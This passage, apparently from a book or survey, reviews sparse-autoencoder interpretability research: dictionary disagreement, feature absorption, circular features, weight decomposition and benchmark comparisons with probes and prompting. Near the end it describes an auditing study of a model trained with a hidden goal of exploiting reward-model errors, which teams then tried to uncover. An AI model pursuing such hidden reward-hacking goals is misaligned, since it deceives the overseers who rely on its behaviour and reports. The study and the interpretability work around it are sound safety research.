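The network may have a long list of real features, with each training run finding a different sample of them. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries to see whether further runs would complete the list. If each unit had an independent 58% chance of being absent from any other dictionary, only about 1% would be absent from all eight others. The actual figure was 35%, so some units recur across many runs while a large minority appear in only one. This could still fit a real list if it contained far more rare features than a dictionary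 has room for, and the units that were active least often did tend to be the unshared ones. But larger dictionaries agreed with each other less than smaller ones, at least at the sizes tested.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how the autoencoders are trained. Longer training increased the overlap, and so did using the older type of autoencoder, which has a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of that type for GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of units were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the autoencoder's loss function, which has many local minima where training can settle. This would be true whether or not the network had a definite set of features.

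### What larger dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a sufficiently large dictionary converges on the network's true features, as researchers had hoped. It calls a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). The results with different starting weights already count against uniqueness. To test the other two properties, Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

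They added single units from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the new unit supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The units that lowered the error usually had directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 units in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 of the next smaller one. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger one's only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

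The remaining units in the larger dictionary mostly overlapped with units in the smaller one. Some were narrower versions of a single unit, as in the feature splitting of 2023. Others resembled several units at once, as a unit for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break down such units, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. It rebuilt a unit for Albert Einstein from units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

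This is good evidence that researchers can divide many of the units further, but weaker evidence that the network itself divides them. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein unit may contain something that its parts lack. A real Einstein feature would probably overlap with "scientist" anyway, since both make many of the same next words likely. The meta-SAE also relies on sparsity, the same criterion whose validity is in question. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

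### A unit that is silent on "short"

Unlike these comparisons, a spelling test has known right answers, since anyone can see whether a word begins with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for matching units in the dictionaries Google DeepMind had published for that model.

In one of them, unit 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe detected the S there and the model could spell the word. Unit 1085, which responded only to variants of "short", was active instead. When the researchers ablated unit 1085, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. This unit's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for unit 6510. But the unit was about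 five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount to the probe's "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction from unit 1085's direction, ablating the unit no longer had much effect. They call it *feature absorption* when a unit for a specific case activates in place of the general one.

The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "sand" then gives the activation vector (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). No word gives (0, 1), because "short" always starts with S. Two different dictionaries rebuild both words exactly:

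| | Direction of unit 1 | Direction of unit 2 | Activations on "sand" | Activations on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful dictionary | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbing dictionary | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the absorbing dictionary because its penalty is lower. Even a small dictionary can absorb features, because absorption needs no extra unit. In the earlier example of "the" in physics text, the dictionary needed a third unit for the combination.

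Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four units recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. The data had a true list of features in the sparse, linear form that the method assumes, yet the learned dictionary still did not match it. Oddities in a real model's dictionary are therefore poor evidence that the model has no definite features of its own.

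The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general unit is completely inactive and one specific unit clearly dominates. They measured absorption only for first letters, and nobody knows the rate for properties such as deception. But many properties, like spelling, have common special cases. A unit for deception could stay inactive on one familiar kind of lie because a separate unit covers it, and a person watching only the deception unit would miss that lie.

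### Errors with a pattern

The reconstruction error would matter less if it were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded about 247,000 activation vectors and fitted a linear map that predicts a dictionary's error on a vector from the vector itself. On vectors left out of the fitting, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary. It could not have predicted random noise.

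A dictionary that ignores certain directions would produce this result. For example, if a dictionary for three-entry vectors ignored the last entry, its error on (3, 4, 2) would be (0, 0, 2), and a linear map could predict that error perfectly. Larger dictionaries also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, so at least some of it seems to consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn.

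In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active units stayed the same. If that trend continues, adding units will never remove it. An autoencoder trained only on this part reconstructed its input less accurately than one trained on the predictable part, and its units were less interpretable. But leaving the unpredictable part out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size, so it isn't noise that the model ignores. Engels and colleagues reduced it somewhat by using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier layers. It may include structure that a sum of a few fixed directions cannot capture.

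### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found some structure of this kind in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they grouped dictionary units with similar directions and rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, another open model, also had circles for days and months.

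A circle needs two dimensions, so it might be two features rather than one. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would count as separate features if they varied independently. The two coordinates of a point on a circle do not vary independently, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

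To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then edited the activation at the day's name, moving its position on the circle from one day to another and replacing the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

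A list of separate directions describes continuous quantities badly. Take a network that represents the time of day as a point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Four units that point right, up, left and down can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two of them active, but none of the four stands for a particular time. The unit that points right is active for half the day, and one can read the time only from two activations together. The penalty on total activation also counts against this solution, because halfway between two directions the two nearest units each have an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a single unit pointing straight at that spot would need only 1.

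Given enough room, the dictionary will therefore tend to use many narrow units. If only the unit nearest to the current time is active, the worst errors are as follows:

| Evenly spaced units | Largest angle to the nearest unit | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.067 |
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.001 |

With 100 units, each covers about 14 minutes. The list of labels does not show that the units form a circle, or that a quarter turn always means six hours. There is no correct number of units, because each additional one reduces the error a little more. Rotating all 100 directions by one degree would also produce an equally good dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this freedom may be one reason why their dictionaries disagreed. On a simple circle, it could explain little of their result. With two sets of twelve evenly spaced units, each unit is at most 15°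 from the nearest one in the other set, and the cosine of 15° is 0.97, well above their threshold.

Goodfire's 2026 post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports how autoencoders handle such shapes in practice. On artificial data with rings, spheres and Möbius strips, the autoencoders sometimes gave each point its own unit and sometimes used a few shared units as coordinates for the whole shape, depending on how many units they used to rebuild each point. The paper behind the post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), works out the theory of both cases. Dictionaries for real models fell between these cases, with units that covered overlapping regions of different sizes. On a curve that represented temperature, for instance, a unit for cold weather was active at one end and a unit for extreme heat at the other.

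The dictionary still contains evidence of the shape, spread over many units. Goodfire's researchers recovered curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping units whose activity was statistically related and examining the space each group spans. They do not expect this to be the most efficient method and are working on other designs. They add that the shapes are only the data structures, and that researchers still have to explain how the model uses them.

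### Whether the circle is continuous

The case against separate directions is strongest if the network uses the points between named values, such as the days of the week. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, by moving the activation in an early layer along a smooth curve drawn through the seven days. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as they would if the model had seven separate states.

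They also found the small shifts for time of day, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. When the researchers moved the activation halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle.

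Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly moved from one of the days towards the centre, not along the arc to its neighbour. A dictionary with one unit for each day would describe this fairly well, since a lower activation would correspond to lower confidence. But it would lose the order of the days, which the model needs if it calculates with the circle.

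Weekdays are an easy case for a list because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues have not tested colours or other quantities that vary smoothly. The length of a line of text takes many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a language model's count of this length as a position on a curved manifold. If a dictionary covers each range of lengths with a different unit, no single unit represents length. So the geometric objection holds for some features and not others, and researchers have to test each shape they find.

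### Patterns in the data and parts of the computation

GPT-2 also arranged the days of the week in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. It may use the circle for something else. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which such circles arose from regularities in the training data, and one in which a model arranged a cyclic concept in a circle but didn't use the circle for the computation.

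*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, treats this problem as fundamental. A dictionary can describe the activations well and still miss what the network computes from them. Suppose a small network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes x − y, and its only possible inputs are (10, 11), (11, 10), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A dictionary with a single unit for "both numbers are large", with the direction (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds these as (10.5, 10.5) twice and (0.5, 0.5) twice, which accounts for 99% of the variance. The network's outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 1, but on the rebuilt vectors they are all 0, because the difference between x and y lies entirely in the 1% that the dictionary leaves out.

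Running the network on the rebuilt vectors or training a transcoder would immediately expose this mistake. But neither would settle how to divide what the dictionary captures, such as whether "red square" should be one unit or two. When a commenter asked whether the post contained a conclusive argument, one of its authors replied that it did not, which was why the title includes "may".

### Splitting the weights

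Several of these researchers have instead tried to decompose the weights. If the network ignores a pattern in the data, it should have no weights devoted to that pattern. In the example above, the only weights are 1 and −1, so any account of them has to describe a subtraction.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) takes its criteria from earlier work by Braun and others. The pieces must add up to the original weights. As few pieces as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input, and each piece should be as simple as possible. The simplest piece of a weight matrix, called a *rank-one* piece, measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. For example, take the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which turns (3, 0) into (3, 3) and (0, 2) into (2, −2). Two ways to split it are:

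| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Pieces needed for (3, 0) | Pieces needed for (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | reads (1, 0), writes (1, 1) | reads (0, 1), writes (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second split | reads (1, 1), writes (1, 0) | reads (1, −1), writes (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Both splits add up to W. If the network's inputs always look like (3, 0) or (0, 2), the criteria select the first split, because each input then uses only one piece. The choice still depends on the data, but each piece is part of the network's own weights.

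In a real network, the difficult part is working out which pieces matter for a given input. The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated this from gradients. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead learns an importance between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input, and checks it by randomly removing pieces rated unimportant while requiring the output to stay the same. A third method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, looks for the removals that do the most damage, which is a harder test because random removals can miss a combination of pieces that matters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes VPD as replacing each weight matrix with more rank-one pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, plus a remainder for whatever they don't cover.

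*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers trained the model on part of the Pile, then split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, only about 10,000 of which were used. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token position, or about 2% of those in use. The pieces include the attention weights, which sparse autoencoders and transcoders have handled poorly. The researchers also built attribution graphs from the pieces for some prompts. These results show that a small language model's weights can be split so that each input needs few pieces, but not yet that these are the only pieces that would meet the method's criteria.

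One small test of whether the pieces are real is to edit them. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study, retrained selected pieces of the same model and got better results after switching to the single piece whose description mentioned only German. We would hope for this result if the piece does what its label suggests, though it is one example.

Scale is the main weakness. Llama 3 8B has about 120 times as many weights as the model in this experiment, and researchers already have sparse autoencoders for models of that size. VPD's developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about when they announced it. *Weights Read and Write Features*, which proposes a rival method, disputes this and says that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. The researchers behind the rival method have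 an interest in that conclusion, but by October 2026 the published VPD decomposition of a language model was still that of the four-layer model.

### Several useful maps

Some researchers accept that a dictionary is not the network's own list of features and see no great harm in that. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not the only possible one. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Two different dictionaries can both be right, just as a road map and a geological map of the same region can. A single "San Francisco" feature may be best for one question about a model, and eleven narrower features for another.

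This answers the objections from splitting, from recombined units and from much of the variation between training runs. It answers absorption poorly. When the unit for words that start with S omits "short", it is incomplete, like a road map that leaves out a few arbitrary roads, rather than a description of spelling at a different scale. The argument also doesn't excuse an error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. Even if there are many good maps, some maps are wrong, and researchers need tests to identify them.

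Accepting this reply also means giving up some of what made decomposition attractive, starting with Olah's hope of a complete set of features. If each dictionary omits different things, an inactive unit cannot show that a property is absent, and combining nine dictionaries would not have produced a complete set even for one MLP of a small model. Comparisons between models also become weaker. Saying that two networks share a feature would mean only that both can be described in the same way, and a different dictionary might give a different amount of overlap.

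A map is useful for particular tasks, so anyone who defends a dictionary as a useful map has to name the task and show that the dictionary helps with it. They also have to choose the dictionary before seeing the results, because with enough sizes and starting weights to pick from, a researcher could probably find one whose units support the explanation they already favoured.

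## Tests of features against simpler methods, 2024 to 2026

If a dictionary is a useful description of a network, it should help with measurable tasks, such as detecting a topic in the activations or making the model write about it, and it should do better than simpler methods. Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge unit made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, but a sentence in the prompt would probably have done the same. From 2024, researchers compared dictionaries with prompts, probes and simple averages, and later with dictionaries whose components they had left random.

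### A task with known variables

Such tests need a right answer to compare with, and nobody has a list of a network's true features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) therefore uses a task whose mechanism in GPT-2 Small was already known. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary" by detecting that one name appears twice and copying the other. Three variables describe each prompt: the correct answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

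The researchers built a *supervised dictionary* with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three vectors:

a ≈ average + u_answer + u_repeated + u_order

Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) over prompts whose answer is Mary, and (1, 2) over prompts whose answer is John. Subtracting the overall average from the other two gives a vector for each answer, (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 1) for John. Changing the answer from Mary to John in an activation of (4, 3) means subtracting the Mary vector and adding the John vector, which gives (2, 4). Makelov and colleagues then ran the model on prompts that already had the other answer, and counted how often the edited and unedited activations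 led to the same next token.

With sparse autoencoders, the researchers had to make the same edit by removing one active unit and adding another. A dictionary could succeed trivially if one unit represented both names and their order, because swapping that unit would overwrite everything, so the researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Autoencoders of the 2023 type did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs did nearly as well as the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers could use whichever units worked best, regardless of what those units seemed to mean.

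So a dictionary can capture the variables of a known computation, at least under favourable conditions. The prompts all followed a few templates, and the successful autoencoders were trained only on prompts for this task. Autoencoders of the older type did worse still when trained on general text, as is normal. Anyone who knows the variables well enough to run this test can also build the supervised dictionary, so the study shows what autoencoders can find but gives no reason to prefer them on this task.

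### Steering and detection on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of published dictionary units, so every concept had a unit that supposedly represented it. For each concept, they trained the competing methods on 72 responses that a language model wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary Gemma responses without it.

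The detection test measured how well each method identified passages that contained the concept. To make the test harder, some passages used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, Gemma had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its response. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

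score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question scores zero.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
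| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary unit chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary unit chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, about the simplest method possible, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. In the earlier three-entry example, if French texts average (3, 4, 2) and other texts average (0, 0, 2), the difference is (3, 4, 0), which points along the direction for French. This method beat the dictionary units on both tasks. Its lead in steering was modest, with wins on about 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

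Much of the dictionaries' poor detection score came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the examples to pick the best unit for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They point out that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing units this way did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept well may do little to produce it. The probes are another example, since they were among the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionaries.

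ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction for each concept so that its dot product with the activations detects the concept, and adding it to the activations makes the model write responses that contain the concept. Its steering score was more than three times that of the dictionary units, which also use one direction per concept, so the units' weakness at steering can't come only from the limits of a single direction.

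Some of these results have little bearing on interpretability. Prompting steers well because Gemma was trained to follow instructions, but it doesn't help anyone understand the activations. Counting words detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods without using anything inside the model, so a high detection score here is weak evidence that a method has found something in the network.

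### Choosing better units to steer with

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated dictionaries because of how it chose and labelled the units. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for units in Gemma 2 9B's dictionaries whose activity matched a tag. They counted a unit as active on a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens.

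To measure the match, they used a variant of the F1 score, which combines how often a unit is right when it is active with how many of the tagged posts it finds:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the unit is active, FP the number of untagged posts on which it is active, and FN the number of tagged posts on which it is inactive. In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. Jørgensen and Hansen's setting makes w about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 posts have the tag. One unit is active on 60 of them and on 5 other posts, and a second is active on 90 and on 50 others. The ordinary scores are 0.73 for the first unit and 0.75 for the second, but the adjusted scores are 0.57 and 0.26, so the adjusted score favours the more selective unit.

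They removed rare tags and units that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of unit and tag, and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair. On several forums, the units then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the concept rating alone, so the gap in the overall score came mainly from responses that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering of this kind as "controlled damage" to the model.

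The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, so it is not directly comparable with scores on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. But easier concepts probably don't fully explain the units' higher score, because the selected units still steered better than randomly chosen ones when the researchers used the units' original labels.

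The study is good evidence that dictionaries contain some units that steer well. It is weaker evidence about the typical unit, since the method picks a few dozen from about 131,000. The method also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of dictionaries is that they do not. Someone with thousands of tagged posts could compute a difference in means for each tag directly.

### Probes on difficult data

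The units of a dictionary are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain information about the text that the activations lack. They can help a probe only by presenting the information in a more convenient form. Any benefit should be greatest when labelled examples are scarce, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful units has less to learn than one that can use any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

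In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and others compared dictionary probes with ordinary methods under four difficult conditions: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Dictionary probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve its performance. The researchers also used dictionaries to find badly labelled data and misleading correlations, but got similar results with simpler tools.

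In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on the raw activations performed better on unfamiliar kinds of request than probes on dictionary units did. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Two known defects of dictionaries could explain why they do worse than probes on raw activations in such tests. A probe can use information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. It also avoids absorption, which could keep a unit for harmful requests from activating on one familiar type of request. Neither explanation is a reason to use the dictionary when the goal is a reliable detector.

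### One unit at a time

AxBench averages over hundreds of concepts, so its results don't show how single units behave. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined individual cases in Llama 3.1 8B, using published dictionaries with about 32,000 units for each layer. It first reproduced the basic results from Claude 3 Sonnet. A unit in layer 18 was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

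Other units did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The unit consistently represented a piece of spelling rather than coffee. Another unit, labelled as drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A unit labelled as climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens.

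Labels also failed to distinguish similar units. Five units in layer 18 had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers wrote ten phrases to fit each label and measured how active all five units were on every phrase. The unit with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of phrases. Someone who wanted to suppress talk of cafés would therefore have to test all five units.

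The effects of steering depended heavily on its strength. A small increase in a tennis unit changed the model's answer to "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer. A larger increase produced tennis, but the model soon moved on to other sports. Anthropic had earlier reported a range of strengths within which steering did little harm to a model's general abilities. The paper with the tennis test argues that the harm could also be small because steering had little effect of any kind.

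The authors chose these examples by hand, so the examples give no estimate of how often labels fail. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to make the method doubtful for safety. This is a fair objection to relying on a unit's label without further checks, but a weaker one to the dictionary itself, because in the "coffin" case the activations and the effects of steering were consistent and only the label was wrong.

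### Readable features in random networks

Some of the first evidence for dictionaries was that their units could be given readable labels. In 2025, Thomas Heap and others tested how strong this evidence was by training sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. The autoencoders' units received automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

The likely reasons are the easily described single-token units already seen in the shuffled-weights experiment and the structure that text has before any network processes it. A good description of when a unit is active can reflect the text alone, so a high readability score is not evidence that the network learned the feature. Trained and random networks may still have different features, and the result has no bearing on steering experiments, which measure what a trained network does.

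### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network intact and left parts of the dictionary random. They began with artificial data so that they would know the true features. Each vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 units and set them to use about 20 at a time.

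When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active units on every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but the fourth type recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

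The similar figure for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, at least 65%, would therefore not be enough to conclude that they contained the model's features. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real text, so the recovery rates may be different in language models.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries with 73,728 units on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

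- In the *frozen decoder*, each unit's direction stayed at its random starting value, and training could change only when the unit was active.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what a unit responds to stayed random, and training could change the unit's threshold and its direction.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

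The third version was based on an observation from ordinary training. After 5% of one run, the dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, though most of its directions were still close to their starting values. This may also help explain why dictionaries with different starting weights end up with different units.

The next table gives the results for one type of autoencoder. The probing test finds the single unit that best identifies a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures its accuracy. The editing test checks whether one fact can be changed without changing others. For example, after the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

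| Dictionary | Variance accounted for | Probing with one unit | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary was also nearly as readable as the trained one. Using automatic descriptions of 200 units, a language model predicted whether a passage would activate a unit with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen dictionary and 90% for the trained one. Even with a frozen encoder, prediction accuracy was above 70% for about 30% of the units. One likely reason is that texts with similar content have similar activations, so the texts furthest along a random direction often have something in common.

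### How to read a tie with a random baseline

Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that passing a test cannot show that training found the network's features if a partly random dictionary does as well on that test as a trained one. They describe their work as a critique of the tests and say explicitly that it is not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

The ties are also only partial, because no single restricted version matched the trained dictionary on every test. The paper's summary compares the trained dictionary with the best restricted version on each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across two models, three layers and several designs, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they always accounted for more of the variance.

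The restricted dictionaries also learn a good deal. With a frozen decoder, training still determines when each unit is active, and the probing test depends only on that. Soft-frozen directions can also move partway toward a true feature, because they only have to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. For example, if a starting direction r is perpendicular to a feature f, the unit-length direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start would practically never put a unit within reach of a full match with a given feature, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a perpendicular feature. This lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so partial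 matches are probably not the whole explanation.

Chance explains part of the probing result. With more than 70,000 units, some will follow almost any concept by accident, and the test uses labelled examples to pick the best one. Training had not shaped what the frozen encoder's units respond to, yet picking the best one still gave a score of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The editing score has a different weakness. It averages whether the chosen fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing fails the first test, passes the second and scores 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One restricted dictionary for Llama accounted for none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Ties in those layers mostly show that no dictionary edited the model well.

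Makelov and colleagues had included a similar control. On the task with two names, a dictionary with frozen random directions did significantly worse at editing than a trained one, which agrees with the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 in the table. Completely random directions therefore work poorly for changing what a model does, and tests of causal effects can distinguish them from trained ones, provided the edits work. Readability scores are much less useful for this.

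### Finding a goal nobody had named

The comparisons above all begin with a known concept. The most favourable evidence for features comes from a test in which the investigators did not know what they were looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the same goal as in the case studied with attribution graphs. They gave the model to four teams and asked them to find out what was wrong with it, without revealing its goal or training.

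Three teams found the hidden goal. Their methods included searching with a sparse autoencoder, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and reading its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. This was a more realistic test than AxBench, because an auditor of a new model usually does not know which problem to look for.

The audit shows that investigators can use a dictionary as part of a successful search for a problem that nobody has described to them. It does not show how much the dictionary contributed. The successful teams could also examine the training data, which included long descriptions of the errors in reward models, and a team with the data and no dictionary might have succeeded too. The audit also involved only four teams and one model, which is too few to compare methods.

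Kenny Peng and others proposed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders have a mixed record because they are often poor tools for acting on known concepts but good ones for discovering unknown concepts. Acting on known concepts includes steering a model towards a chosen topic and detecting harmful requests, while discovering unknown ones includes auditing a model for unexpected behaviour. They also suggest uses outside AI, such as finding patterns in text that researchers in the social and health sciences had not thought to look for.

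The distinction fits most of the evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require people to know the concepts beforehand. Nobody knew beforehand about the three base64 features in the one-layer model. A dictionary that loses to a probe at detecting a known property may therefore still be useful for understanding.

A higher score also doesn't show that a probe provides understanding, because the probe may detect something the network has not computed, as with the dog heads. For explaining a mechanism, a detector with a slightly lower score may be more valuable if it corresponds to a step in the network's computation.

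The losses count against the stronger claim that each unit is the network's own representation of the concept on its label. If that were true, the units should track those concepts closely and steer the model at least as well as an average of a few dozen examples. Bad labels may explain many of the losses, but researchers depend on labels to find units in a dictionary of millions. The losses also matter for safety uses such as monitoring, where people know what they want to detect and need as few errors as possible.

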